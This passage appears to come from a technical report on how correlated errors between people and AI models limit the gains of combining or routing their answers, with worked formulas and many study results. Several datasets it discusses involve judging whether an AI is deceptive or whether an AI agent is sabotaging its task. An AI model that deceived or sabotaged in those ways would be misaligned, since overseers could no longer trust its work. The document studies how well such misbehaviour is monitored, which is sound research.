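That cut-off comes from giving both estimates equal weight. With the best weights, the model's estimate adds nothing only when the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.67 here. Above that, the best weight on the model is negative. The model's error is then largely an exaggerated copy of the person's, so subtracting a little of the model's estimate removes some of their shared error.

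The same pattern appears in classification. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, assume that each party has a hidden score for every possible label. The true label has a higher average score than the others, by an amount that measures the party's ability, and random noise with standard deviation σ is added to each score. The noise has correlation ρ between the two parties. If their abilities are a_H and a_M, the accuracy of the best combination rises with

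r = (1/σ) × √[(a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ a_H a_M) / (1 − ρ²)].

Increasing the correlation ρ lowers r while ρ is below the ratio of the smaller ability to the larger, and raises r above that point. Suppose σ is 1, the model's ability is 2 and the person's is 1. The model alone has an r of 2. The team's r is 2.24 when ρ is 0, exactly 2 when ρ is 0.5, and 2.24 again when ρ is 0.8. Adding the person therefore improves r unless ρ is 0.5.

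The gain at high correlation is hard to obtain in practice. It requires the full scores and a good estimate of ρ, and a router that only picks one of two answers can't do the subtraction this gain depends on. In this formula, ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, not φ, so an analyst has to convert a measured φ before using it here.

Steyvers and colleagues fitted their model to 4,800 distorted photographs that 145 people and five image classifiers had sorted into 16 classes. They call a mixed pair complementary if it beats both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers, which is an unusual use of the term. They found a limit on complementarity in this sense, mainly on how far the partners can differ in ability. The estimated correlation between partners' scores was about 0.4 in mixed pairs and about 0.7 in pairs of people. At the correlations they used for their predictions, and assuming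 equal noise, a person needs at least 72% of a classifier's ability to be a better partner for it than a second classifier. If the person's and the classifier's scores were uncorrelated, 41% would be enough.

Guo and colleagues make a much stronger claim. They state as a theorem that when error correlation exceeds a critical value, ρ*, no rule based on two answers and their confidence scores can beat the better team member. They measure error correlation with φ, and their proof starts from this section's formula for the joint error rate.

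The threshold fails a simple check. For two parties with the same accuracy a, their equation reduces to

ρ* = a²/(1 − a).

At 80% accuracy, the equation gives a threshold correlation, ρ*, of 3.2. No correlation can exceed 1, so the threshold would never apply. The paper's text gives 0.8 for the same case because it approximates ρ* as the accuracy, a, but the approximation matches the equation only at 50% accuracy. A footnote does limit the equation to parties that are close to chance, and by 62% accuracy it already gives a value above 1. Guo and colleagues also write that higher accuracy makes complementarity harder to achieve, although their threshold rises with accuracy in both the equation and the approximation.

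The theorem can be tested without their equation. Two equally accurate parties with error rate e disagree on a share 2e(1 − e)(1 − φ) of items, and each is right in half of the disagreements. A signal that picks the right answer in a share q of them therefore gives

gain = (q − ½) × 2e(1 − e)(1 − φ).

At 80% accuracy, a weak confidence signal that is right in 60% of disagreements adds 3.2 percentage points when φ is 0, 1.9 when φ is 0.4 and 0.3 when φ is 0.9. The gain shrinks steadily as φ rises but stays above zero at every φ below 1. For the theorem to hold, confidence would have to become worthless in all disagreements at some φ below 1. The proof sketch supports only the weaker claim that confidence becomes worthless as φ approaches 1.

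Their formula for the best possible team has a similar problem. For two parties at 80% with uncorrelated errors and no bias towards either answer, it gives 97.7%, above the oracle ceiling of 96%. For the same pair, the formula of Steyvers and colleagues gives 88.3% with uncorrelated errors, 84.3% at a score correlation of 0.4, and 81.3% at 0.8.

The paper's data are more useful than the theorem. Guo and colleagues analysed 4,000 human-AI pairs from the photograph experiment. Pairs below the predicted threshold gained 4.2 points on average, and pairs above it gained 0.3 (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.8). This is good evidence that correlation reduces the gain, but weak evidence that a gain is impossible above the threshold, because a gain that shrinks gradually as correlation rises would produce similar averages.

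A real threshold does appear when nobody knows how good the model is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who forecasts some quantity and also sees an AI's forecast. If the person knows how both forecasts relate to each other and to the outcome, the AI's forecast helps whenever it carries some information about the outcome that the person's own forecast lacks. The correlation of the errors doesn't matter. But suppose the person knows only a range of possibilities for the AI's quality, and wants a rule that is sure to beat ignoring the AI across the whole range. In their main model, with normally distributed errors, such a rule exists only if

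γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's forecast that is noise).

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two parties' errors that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecast and the outcome. If a quarter of the variance in the person's forecast is noise, γ must be less than a quarter of δ. If the person is very accurate, the errors can have almost no positive correlation. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any δ above zero is enough.

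This threshold limits what anyone can promise before seeing outcomes. A team above it may still gain, and paired data on forecasts and outcomes could show how. The limit probably matters in practice, because Byun and Wilder found that people's errors were positively correlated with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 in both sets of forecasts they examined.

### Gains that confidence alone cannot guarantee

Low correlation doesn't guarantee a gain either, even when both parties' confidence is calibrated. If a party is calibrated, then, for example, 70% of the scans it gives a 70% chance of cancer do show cancer. Averaging two calibrated parties' probabilities, or following whichever party is more certain, may still not make the team more accurate.

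An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A person and a model each estimate the chance of cancer in the same 120 scans. The person gives 100 of them a 70% chance, and 70 of those show cancer. The model gives 50 of them a 40% chance, and 20 of those show cancer. The two groups share 30 scans, none of which show cancer. Each party is certain and right about every scan outside its own group.

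The average probability on the 30 shared scans is 55%, so the team wrongly reports cancer on all 30. The person is wrong on the same 30, while the model is wrong on the 20 cancers to which it gave 40%. Adding another 120 scans with the roles exchanged leaves each party wrong on 50 of the 240 scans and the team wrong on 60. Following the more confident party leads to the same 60 errors. Yet the person and the model are never wrong on the same scan, so the oracle ceiling is 100%. Their φ is −0.26.

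The example follows a construction by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider fixed rules that turn the members' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no, and call a rule reliable if it does no worse than the least accurate member on any task. They prove that a reliable rule must essentially always follow the same member.

This is because calibration describes each party separately. The person's 70% is correct over all 100 scans, but none of those the model puts at 40% are cancers. Neither party's record alone would reveal this.

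The theorem rules out a guarantee based on calibration alone, but a particular team may still gain, and gains need not be rare. Peng and colleagues point out that successful methods use something their setting leaves out. Condorcet's majority gets its guarantee from independence, while methods such as learning to defer get theirs from joint data on the parties' predictions and the outcomes. Since nobody can count on a person and a model to err independently, Peng and colleagues recommend collecting the joint data.

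The result is also limited to yes-or-no tasks, deterministic rules, and accuracy measured by counting errors. If accuracy is instead measured by squared error in the probabilities, a plain average of the parties' probabilities never does worse than the worse party.

The one exception within that scope is that a rule may safely switch to another member who is completely certain, because a calibrated member who gives a probability of 0% or 100% is always right. Peng and colleagues suggest a division of labour on this basis, in which one member decides and the other only overrides obvious mistakes, much as automated systems call lines in tennis. A stated probability of 95% would not be enough, because the 5% of cases in which that member is wrong may be the ones in which the two disagree.

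## Measuring the correlation from answers to the same items

To measure the correlation instead of assuming independence, an analyst needs human and model answers to the same items, recorded item by item. The joint error rate is then the share of items that both the person and the model got wrong. People should answer without seeing the model's output, and they and the model should get the same question, background material and answer choices. Each record should include who answered, what they chose and whether they were right.

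Shi and colleagues collected such data on eight datasets from six areas of AI oversight, including fact-checking, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. In July and August 2026, 416 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. Three people judged each item in each of three conditions, two of which offered help from a model. Only the condition without help can show how far errors overlap when people and models work separately. The people's answer to each item is the one they gave most often, and the model's is the most common of its five attempts.

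### From four cells to φ

The items fall into four groups, depending on whether only people, only Sonnet, both or neither were right. The last column shows the share of items that would fall in each group if people and Sonnet kept their accuracies of 62.5% and 65.3% but made independent errors.

| | Observed | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 40.8% |
| Only the people right | 12.7% | 21.7% |
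| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% | 24.5% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 13.0% |

The joint error rate is 9.0 percentage points higher than independence implies. Dividing this excess by the product of the two standard deviations, 0.230, gives a φ of 0.39. Shi and colleagues report 0.41, which comes from the 3,163 items they had set aside for testing, as does the 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

The same excess reduces the gain available to a perfect router from 21.7 points to 12.7, and the routers Shi and colleagues tried achieved very little of that gain on average.

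People were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, and on about 76% of the items it got right. If their errors were independent, both figures would be 62.5%. Instead of using 62.5% throughout, a simulation can give the person a 36.7% chance of being right when Sonnet is wrong and about a 76% chance when it is right. This reproduces the observed joint error rate without further modelling.

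A less accurate partner can correct more of a model's errors than a more accurate one. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were less accurate overall than either model.

Combining all items in one table can hide opposite patterns for different kinds of error. In the SafeAgentBench dataset, people and Sonnet judged whether a household robot should carry out a task. On tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted. On safe tasks, Sonnet correctly accepted 15 that people refused, and people correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused. If a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, the analyst should use separate tables for dangerous and safe items.

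### How precise the estimate is

A bootstrap estimates how much φ might change with a different sample of items. The analyst draws items at random from the data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates φ. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the φ values form a 95% confidence interval. Each draw must keep the human and model answers to an item together, because drawing them separately would destroy the correlation.

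With 3,163 items and a φ of 0.41, the variation between items gives an interval of about 0.03 on either side, which is narrow enough to distinguish 0.41 from 0.60.

However, resampling only items treats the raters as fixed. Eleven people gave all the unassisted answers to SafeAgentBench, about 175 each, so one careless rater could noticeably change the result. To account for this, the analyst can also draw people with replacement, independently of the items, and keep the answers that the drawn people gave to the drawn items. Shi and colleagues did this for the accuracy of individual raters. On 58 questions about bias, three-person votes and individual raters were both right 37.9% of the time. The interval was 26% to 50% for the votes, from resampling items, and 24% to 55% for individuals, from resampling items and people.

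Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that studies use at least 1,000 items per party, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. They studied a measure closely related to φ, and the advice carries over. In jobs such as cancer screening, errors are much rarer, and the number of errors matters more than the number of items. If a person and a model each err on 2% of 1,000 items, one more shared error raises φ by about 0.05.

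### Differences between tasks

Shi and colleagues have not released the individual ratings, but φ can be calculated from two accuracies and an oracle ceiling. The values below use their published figures for the test items to compare the three-person vote with Sonnet.

| Dataset and task | Items | People right | Sonnet right | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench: should a robot carry out a task? | 511 | 84.7% | 78.3% | 0.56 |
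| CulturalBench: facts about cultures | 1,227 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 0.42 |
| Liars' Bench: is an AI's message deceptive? | 371 | 46.9% | 46.6% | 0.41 |
| BBEH-Safety: reasoning puzzles | 238 | 39.9% | 49.2% | 0.37 |
| FACTS: facts found by searching | 240 | 80.4% | 81.2% | 0.33 |
| Attune: which reply did a user prefer? | 412 | 46.1% | 53.4% | 0.18 |
| SHADE-Arena: is an AI agent sabotaging its task? | 106 | 61.0% | 68.9% | 0.13 |
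| Diff-Aware: bias and fairness | 58 | 37.9% | 84.5% | −0.06 |

The φ values for the two smallest datasets are very uncertain. When errors are nearly independent, the standard error of φ is about 1/√n for n items, so the 95% margins of error are about ±0.19 for SHADE-Arena and ±0.26 for Diff-Aware. Even so, φ clearly differs between the larger datasets, so using the overall value of 0.41 for a new task could greatly overestimate or underestimate the correlation.

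People and Sonnet had a joint error rate of 20.9% on the test items, higher than their accuracies on each dataset would predict. Multiplying their overall error rates gives 11.7%, and multiplying their error rates within each dataset and then averaging gives 13.4%. More than four-fifths of the excess over 11.7% therefore comes from people and Sonnet failing on the same items within a dataset, which only paired data can show.

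### What distorts the estimate

When an answer key is wrong, two correct answers are scored as a shared error. Suppose a person and a model err independently on 10% and 20% of two-option questions, as in the earlier invented example, and one key in ten is wrong. The measured joint error rate is then 9% instead of 2%, and φ is 0.26 instead of zero.

Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of a dataset's labels to be correct. If a random 10% were wrong and every question had two options, the true φ would be about 0.36, only slightly lower than the measured 0.39, because a wrong label also makes some shared errors look like shared successes. If a wrong label always made both parties look wrong, as it usually would on open-ended questions, the true φ would be about 0.24. Wrong labels could therefore explain some of the overlap but not all of it, as long as they are unrelated to how difficult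 the questions are.

Some labels in the data look doubtful. In one SHADE-Arena transcript, the agent had taken data as the model described, yet the verdict "suspicious" was labeled wrong. To measure how much such labels matter, an analyst can ask experts to recheck a random sample from each of the four cells. Rechecking only the items that both parties got wrong would correct the answer key in only one direction and make φ too low. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible label errors. Removing them changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, so bad labels were not the main reason the models failed together.

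Committee votes also change φ, because they remove individual slips. By the published figures, a single rater was wrong on about 41% of Shi and colleagues' test items, and the three-person vote on about 35%. In both cases, the human answer and Sonnet's were both wrong on about 21% of all items. Almost all the errors that voting removed were therefore on items that Sonnet got right, where the team needed the person less. This raises φ from about 0.33 for a single rater to 0.41 for the vote. An analyst simulating one doctor working with a model should use the single-rater value.

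The choice of items also affects the joint error rate and φ. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, since a nearly perfect model leaves little for people to correct. They rejected two tests on which it scored about 96%. Their joint error rate of 22% therefore describes tasks that are hard for models, and would be too high an estimate for routine work. The effect on φ is harder to predict. In the earlier example with 800 easy and 200 hard items, φ is 0.17 over all the items, but an analyst who tested only the hard ones would find a φ of zero and a joint error rate of 18%. Both parties fail more often on the hard items, but testing only those items removes much of the variation in difficulty that makes their errors correlate.

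Shi and colleagues found two faults in how they had collected and graded answers, either of which would have distorted their comparison between conditions. On the FACTS questions, leftover answers from an earlier collection gave the unassisted condition 7.26 answers per question, against about 3.15 in the assisted ones. Larger panels vote more accurately, so unassisted people looked better than they were, and help from a model appeared to do harm. On CulturalBench, the grading program accepted only one format for a list of true-or-false answers. It dropped 25.8% of the unassisted answers but only 0.08% of those in one assisted condition, where the interface controlled what people could type. They removed the leftover answers and rewrote the program, but neither fault would have produced an error message.

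Grading programs can also score models incorrectly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that a program that took the first letter of a response as the answer misstated one wordy model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. If the same program misreads two models' answers to the same items, it records shared errors that neither model made.

The raters may not have worked alone, since Shi and colleagues don't know how many used the internet. If some asked a chatbot, their answers would contain a model's errors, and the measured φ would probably be higher than it is for people working unaided.

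### Other measures of shared error

Researchers also report chance-corrected agreement on errors. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a version called error consistency to compare people with image classifiers. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, to whether each answer was right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

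Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement is calculated assuming independence. In Shi and colleagues' full data, observed agreement is 71.8% and expected agreement is 53.8%, so κ is 0.39, the same as φ to two decimal places. The two measures are equal when the parties are equally accurate, but otherwise κ is closer to zero, sometimes by a lot. In the earlier case of a person who errs on 2% of items and a model that errs on 30%, a φ of 0.2 corresponds to a κ of only 0.08, although the model also errs on nearly all the items the person gets wrong.

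Geirhos and colleagues found that κ between people and classifiers was close to zero in two of three experiments with altered images, while the classifiers' errors were highly consistent with one another. They did not compute confidence intervals for individual models' scores that would allow a reliable ranking. Klein and colleagues later used a bootstrap to compute such intervals for a larger set of classifiers. The gap between people and classifiers held up, but many of the differences between classifiers did not. Klein and colleagues also interpret κ as a copying rate. If two parties are equally accurate, a κ of 0.39 is what would result if one copied the other's success or failure on 39% of items and performed independently on the rest.

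φ is more convenient for simulating a team because it enters the formula for the joint error rate directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, prefers φ because kappa mixes the dependence between errors with how common the errors are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, also report φ/φ_max, the ratio we used in the previous section to find how much of the oracle's gain is lost to shared errors. If a study publishes the four cells, readers can calculate any of these measures.

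Another option is the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each party has a hidden, normally distributed score and errs when that score falls below a threshold. It estimates the correlation between the two scores. For people and Sonnet it is about 0.59, compared with a φ of 0.39. For two-option questions, the formula of Steyvers and colleagues for the best possible combination should use this correlation. Confusing it with φ can greatly change a simulation's predictions. On a set of mathematics problems, Chen found an average φ of 0.53 between models and an average tetrachoric correlation of 0.78. A simulation with hidden scores predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 0.16% of problems when it used the average φ, and on 2.1% when it used the average tetrachoric correlation. All 67 actually failed on 5.2% of problems (17 of 330). Even the right pairwise correlation can therefore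 be insufficient for simulating a team with many members.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used a different measure, how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. The measure is always 100% on two-option questions, but on others it shows whether comparing answers would expose a shared failure. When a person and a model are both wrong, a difference between their answers can prompt a second look, but there is no such prompt if they give the same answer.

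The accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how correlated the errors are. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right. But the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Values for people and models on other tasks

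Few studies report φ between people and current language models, but some publish enough data to estimate it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 items that ask for the best explanation of some facts. People were right 82.5% of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% of the time on items it got wrong. The paper reports a correlation of 0.53, but this is between the model's result on each item and the average result of many people, and averaging removes individual slips. The paper's figures imply a φ of about 0.26 between a single person and the model. Both would be wrong on about 5.6% of items, compared with 2.3% if their errors were independent.

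*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared one model's answers to everyday reasoning problems with those of individual people. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and wording, the model's answers correlated with individual people's answers as well as people's did with each other. The comparison covers all answers, not just errors, so φ can't be calculated from it, but it suggests that on some tasks a model adds no more variety than another person would.

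Other tasks show the opposite pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested people and 18 models on questions meant to be easy for people. People scored lowest on mathematics and algorithms (76%, against 98% for the models) and highest on questions about images (84%, against 83%). Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to the rater rather than to the question or its answer key. In a job that mixes such categories, a person and a model might fail together less often than independence implies. But category averages don't show whether people and models miss the same questions within a category, and most of the excess overlap in Shi and colleagues' data occurred within categories.

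### Values for pairs of language models

Language models often fail on the same items, and the 2026 values for the correlation between models are mostly at least as high as those between people and models. Chen measured an average φ of 0.46 among 15 models on a mixture of benchmarks, and 0.38 on a harder one.

Kohli had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, using the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. The average φ was 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 on three datasets. A standard formula turns φ into an effective number of independent votes:

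effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges. Nine judges with an average φ of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones. On the first dataset their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%.

Kohli also tested whether shared difficulty could explain the overlap, measuring difficulty by disagreement among the 100 people. Simulated judges who voted independently within each difficulty level reached about 94%. Difficulty for people accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall with three levels, and 13.5% with ten. Sorting items by how hard people find them is therefore a poor substitute for paired data, because models may share difficulties that people don't have.

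Errors in numerical answers can be more strongly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between three models, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. That study also shows that such correlations can arise without any contact between models, because the same items lead them to err in the same direction. Once the researchers controlled for the item and the run, errors in separate answers from the same model were almost uncorrelated, with values between −0.01 and 0.03.

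Choosing a model from another developer helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true, using a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. On false claims, the average error correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. But both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs, and with another type of classifier the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs. The joint error rate also depends on how accurate each model is, and it ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. An analyst choosing a second model should therefore compare joint error rates on the actual task, since a pair with a lower error correlation can still fail together more often.

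## Estimating the gain when a model passes its uncertain cases to a person

Measuring φ does not settle how much a team gains from routing. A router uses one party's answer to each item, so the team's accuracy is the model's accuracy on the items it keeps plus the person's accuracy on the deferred items, each weighted by its share of the total. If the model defers a share d of the items,

team's accuracy = (1 − d) × (model's accuracy on kept items) + d × (person's accuracy on deferred items).

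For a fixed routing rule, φ does not appear. Once the rule has sent an item to the person, only the person's answer counts, and it makes no difference whether the model would have got that item wrong. Subtracting what each party scores alone gives two gains:

gain over the model = d × (person's accuracy − model's accuracy, both on deferred items)

gain over the person = (1 − d) × (model's accuracy − person's accuracy, both on kept items).

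A routed team outperforms both the person and the model working alone only if the person does better on the items the model defers and the model does better on the items it keeps.

Benchmark results usually supply the model's part of the formula, because each answer comes with a confidence score. The person's accuracy on the deferred items is harder to find, and it can be lower than their average over all items because some items are hard for both the person and the model. Using that average instead assumes independence, because it treats the person as equally accurate whether the model is sure or unsure.

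### A worked example

In another hypothetical example, a model is right on 80% of items and defers the 30% it is least sure of, where it would be right half the time. The deferred items account for 15 of its 20 percentage points of error, so it is right on 92.9% of the items it keeps (65 out of 70). A person working alone averages 75%.

If the person also scores 75% on the deferred items, the team scores 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 87.5%, which is 7.5 points above the model alone. If the person scores 55% there, the gain shrinks to 1.5 points. At 45%, the team does 1.5 points worse than the model. Delegation improves accuracy only if the person scores above 50% on those items, which is the model's score on them.

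A small correlation is enough to produce these results. Suppose errors are independent within the deferred items and within the kept items. A person who scores 55% on deferred items must score 83.6% on kept ones to average 75%. The model and the person are then both wrong on 22.5% of deferred items (50% of 45%) and 1.2% of kept items (7.1% of 16.4%), or 7.6% of all items. If errors were independent across all items, the figure would be 5%. The excess of 2.6 points corresponds to a correlation (φ) of about 0.15.

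| Person right on deferred items | Person right on kept items | Both wrong, all items | φ | Team's accuracy | Gain over the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 5.0% | 0 | 87.5% | +7.5 |
| 55% | 83.6% | 7.6% | 0.15 | 81.5% | +1.5 |
| 45% | 87.9% | 8.9% | 0.22 | 78.5% | −1.5 |

A φ of 0.15 removes four-fifths of the gain predicted for a router based on the model's confidence. It would lower the gain of a perfect router much less, from 15.0 points to 12.4, because a perfect router picks out individual items on which the person is right. A confidence-based router passes on all the items on which the model is uncertain, and the person is less accurate on these because they tend to be hard for both. In the data of Shi and colleagues, φ between Sonnet and a single rater was about 0.33.

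Errors with the same φ can also leave the gain unchanged. Suppose the person scores 75% on both groups of items but, among the deferred ones, errs only where the model would have erred. If errors on the kept items are independent, φ is again about 0.22, but the team gains the full 7.5 points. An analyst therefore can't calculate the routing gain from φ without knowing how the person's errors relate to the model's confidence.

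Using the person's average accuracy can also lead an analyst to set the threshold in the wrong place. Deferring an item helps when the person is more accurate than the model at that level of model confidence, so the best threshold is where the two accuracies cross. An analyst who assumes the person is 75% accurate at every level will defer all items at levels where the model scores below 75%, including many on which the person would do even worse than the model.

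### Low ceilings and poor routers

A small gain can mean that people could correct few of the model's errors, or that the router failed to find the errors they could correct. The appendix of Shi and colleagues separates these causes by writing the gain over the model as

(share of items deferred where only the person is right) − (share of items deferred where only the model is right).

In the worked example, a person who scores 55% on deferred items corrects the model on 8.25% of all items and replaces a right answer with a wrong one on 6.75%, for a net gain of 1.5 points. On a further 4.2% of items, only the person is right, but the model keeps them because it was confident. A router that always chose the right answer when either had it would gain 12.4 points over the model alone.

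Both causes are present in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 1,886 items from nine sources, covering factual questions, long texts, puzzles and deception. They compared the most common of 20 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with the majority vote of lay participants. For the routing tests, they dropped a set of simple factual questions on which the model scored 98.3%. They tuned the routing rules on 40% of the remaining items and tested them on the other 952.

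The model scored 68.9% on the test items and the people scored 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone, or about four more correct answers. The study was far too small to distinguish that from no gain, since the researchers estimated it had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so delegation could improve on the model's accuracy by at most 8.9 points. Given the 19-point gap in accuracy, the model must have been right and the people wrong on roughly 28%. When only one of them was right, it was the people only about a quarter of the time, and a router would need a good signal to pick out those cases. But the best rule achieved less than a twentieth of the possible 8.9-point gain, so the low maximum doesn't fully explain why the gain was so small.

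Xu and colleagues also examined the items on which the model was least confident, taking the lowest 10% from most sources and 20% from a set of reasoning puzzles. On the 122 such items in the test data, the model scored 37.7% and people scored 35.2%, well below their average of 49.9%. An analyst who assumed that people would match their average on these items would expect them to beat the model by 12.2 points, but they did 2.5 points worse.

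Some of that drop reflects the mix of tasks, since people found the puzzles hard overall. Weighting people's average on each source by its share of the 122 items gives 45.3%, so the mix explains about a third of the drop. The rest comes from people doing worse on the model's uncertain items within a source. A perfect router would still have scored 53.3% on these items. People could correct many of the model's errors on them, but deferring all 122 would also have discarded many of the model's correct answers.

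Confidence scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones on the deception tasks, in which participants and the model read transcripts and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, was about 0.50, no better than chance. In one set of transcripts, about sabotage by AI agents, people and the model disagreed on 60% of the verdicts. Because these were yes-or-no questions, either the person or the model was right in each disagreement, and always choosing the right verdict would have given high accuracy. Recalibrating the scores would not have helped make that choice, because they contained no information about which verdicts were wrong.

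### Routing when people and models are equally good

The people and models in Shi and colleagues' data had similar accuracy, which increases the most that routing could gain. The researchers tested routing in 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence signal, a way of rescaling it and a pairing of people with a model. For each configuration, they selected the routing policy that did best on the test items. These policies still averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Policies chosen before seeing the test results would probably have done somewhat worse.

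When all the test items are pooled, a rule that compared how consistently people and Sonnet answered each question raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%. A perfect router would have reached 79.1%. The pooled gain can be positive even though the average is −0.3 because it weights datasets by size and compares routing with Sonnet throughout. The average compares routing with whichever party was better on each dataset and includes people who had help from a model.

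Some routers sent people few or no questions. With Gemini, a confidence-threshold rule sent people 54 of 3,163 questions and made 15 of the 418 corrections that people could have provided. A logistic regression on both parties' confidence always chose Gemini. With Sonnet, the logistic regression sent people 83 more questions than the consistency rule did, and using people's answers to those questions corrected 17 errors and introduced 16.

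Confident mistakes were part of the problem. On 39 unsafe household-robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so the consistency rule kept that answer even though people had the right one. Any threshold on this kind of confidence that sent those tasks to a person would have sent every other task too.

On some tasks, a model's uncertainty indicates that a person will do better. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which at most three of Sonnet's five attempts agreed. Among these, people alone were right on 33 questions about culture and Sonnet alone on 17, while on reasoning puzzles people alone were right on 11 and Sonnet alone on 17. Using a single threshold to pass uncertain cases to a person would therefore improve results on the culture questions but worsen them on the reasoning puzzles.

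The researchers also had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, decide whether a person or an AI should answer each question, using rules drawn from the earlier study by Xu and colleagues. Averaged over the eight datasets, this router did about one point worse than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and about 15 points worse than a perfect router. The patterns the earlier study found in where people outperform AI evidently did not carry over to these tasks.

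### A gain in fact-checking

Routing worked better in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study of fact-checking. People and a model with web search judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The model judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable judgements that agreed with the most common one. The model alone scored 87.7%, and a majority vote of the people scored 80.6%. Using the people's vote wherever the model's confidence was 62% or lower raised the score to 89.3%.

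That rule deferred 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total. On these, the model's accuracy was 60.5%, 27 points below its overall average, while the people's was 71.3%, only 9 points below theirs. The formula gives a gain of 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points, which matches the observed gain. Even in this case, where routing succeeded, assuming independence would nearly double the estimate to 2.9 points, because it would use the people's overall average of 80.6%. The researchers chose the threshold from those that performed best on the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the model alone.

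Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's confidence being fairly well calibrated and to people's accuracy falling less than the model's as that confidence dropped. The type of task may also matter. The raters could search the web, so a fact the model had failed to establish was not necessarily hard for them. Routing between unassisted people and a model also did well on questions that call for a web search in both of the other studies, gaining 1.6 points in Xu and colleagues' study and 5.0 points in Shi and colleagues' study when people were paired with Sonnet. Xu and colleagues found that the questions only people got right needed a single lookup, while the model did better on questions that chained several facts together.

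The person's accuracy on deferred items can also change. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the model's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, the accuracy of the majority vote on the deferred sentences rose to 84.5% and the team's accuracy rose to 91.3%. In a later round, after the pool of raters had more practice, individual unassisted accuracy on all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The team then scored 90.3% with unassisted raters, and showing them the search results and quotations no longer made a detectable difference. An estimate based on new raters may therefore be out of date within months.

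### Recorded decisions in breast screening

The strongest evidence for deferral comes from breast screening. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated deferral in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, using decisions that German radiologists had made in ordinary practice without AI. The AI decided the scans it gave a very low or very high cancer score, and the radiologist's recorded decision was used for the rest. The researchers set the two cut-offs on separate data, then tested the scheme on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans from two sites that were not involved in building the AI.

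| | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI with referral to the radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than the radiologists on both measures, but the team was better than the radiologists on both. The team also cleared 63% of the normal scans without a radiologist. The two gain formulas show how a weaker partner can help. Judging by the reported rates, the AI's cut-off when working alone lay between the two referral cut-offs, so it made the same decisions on the scans it kept as it did when working alone. The team's detection rate was therefore 5.2 points higher than the AI's entirely because the radiologists did better on the referred scans, and 2.6 points higher than the radiologists' entirely because the AI did better on the scans it kept.

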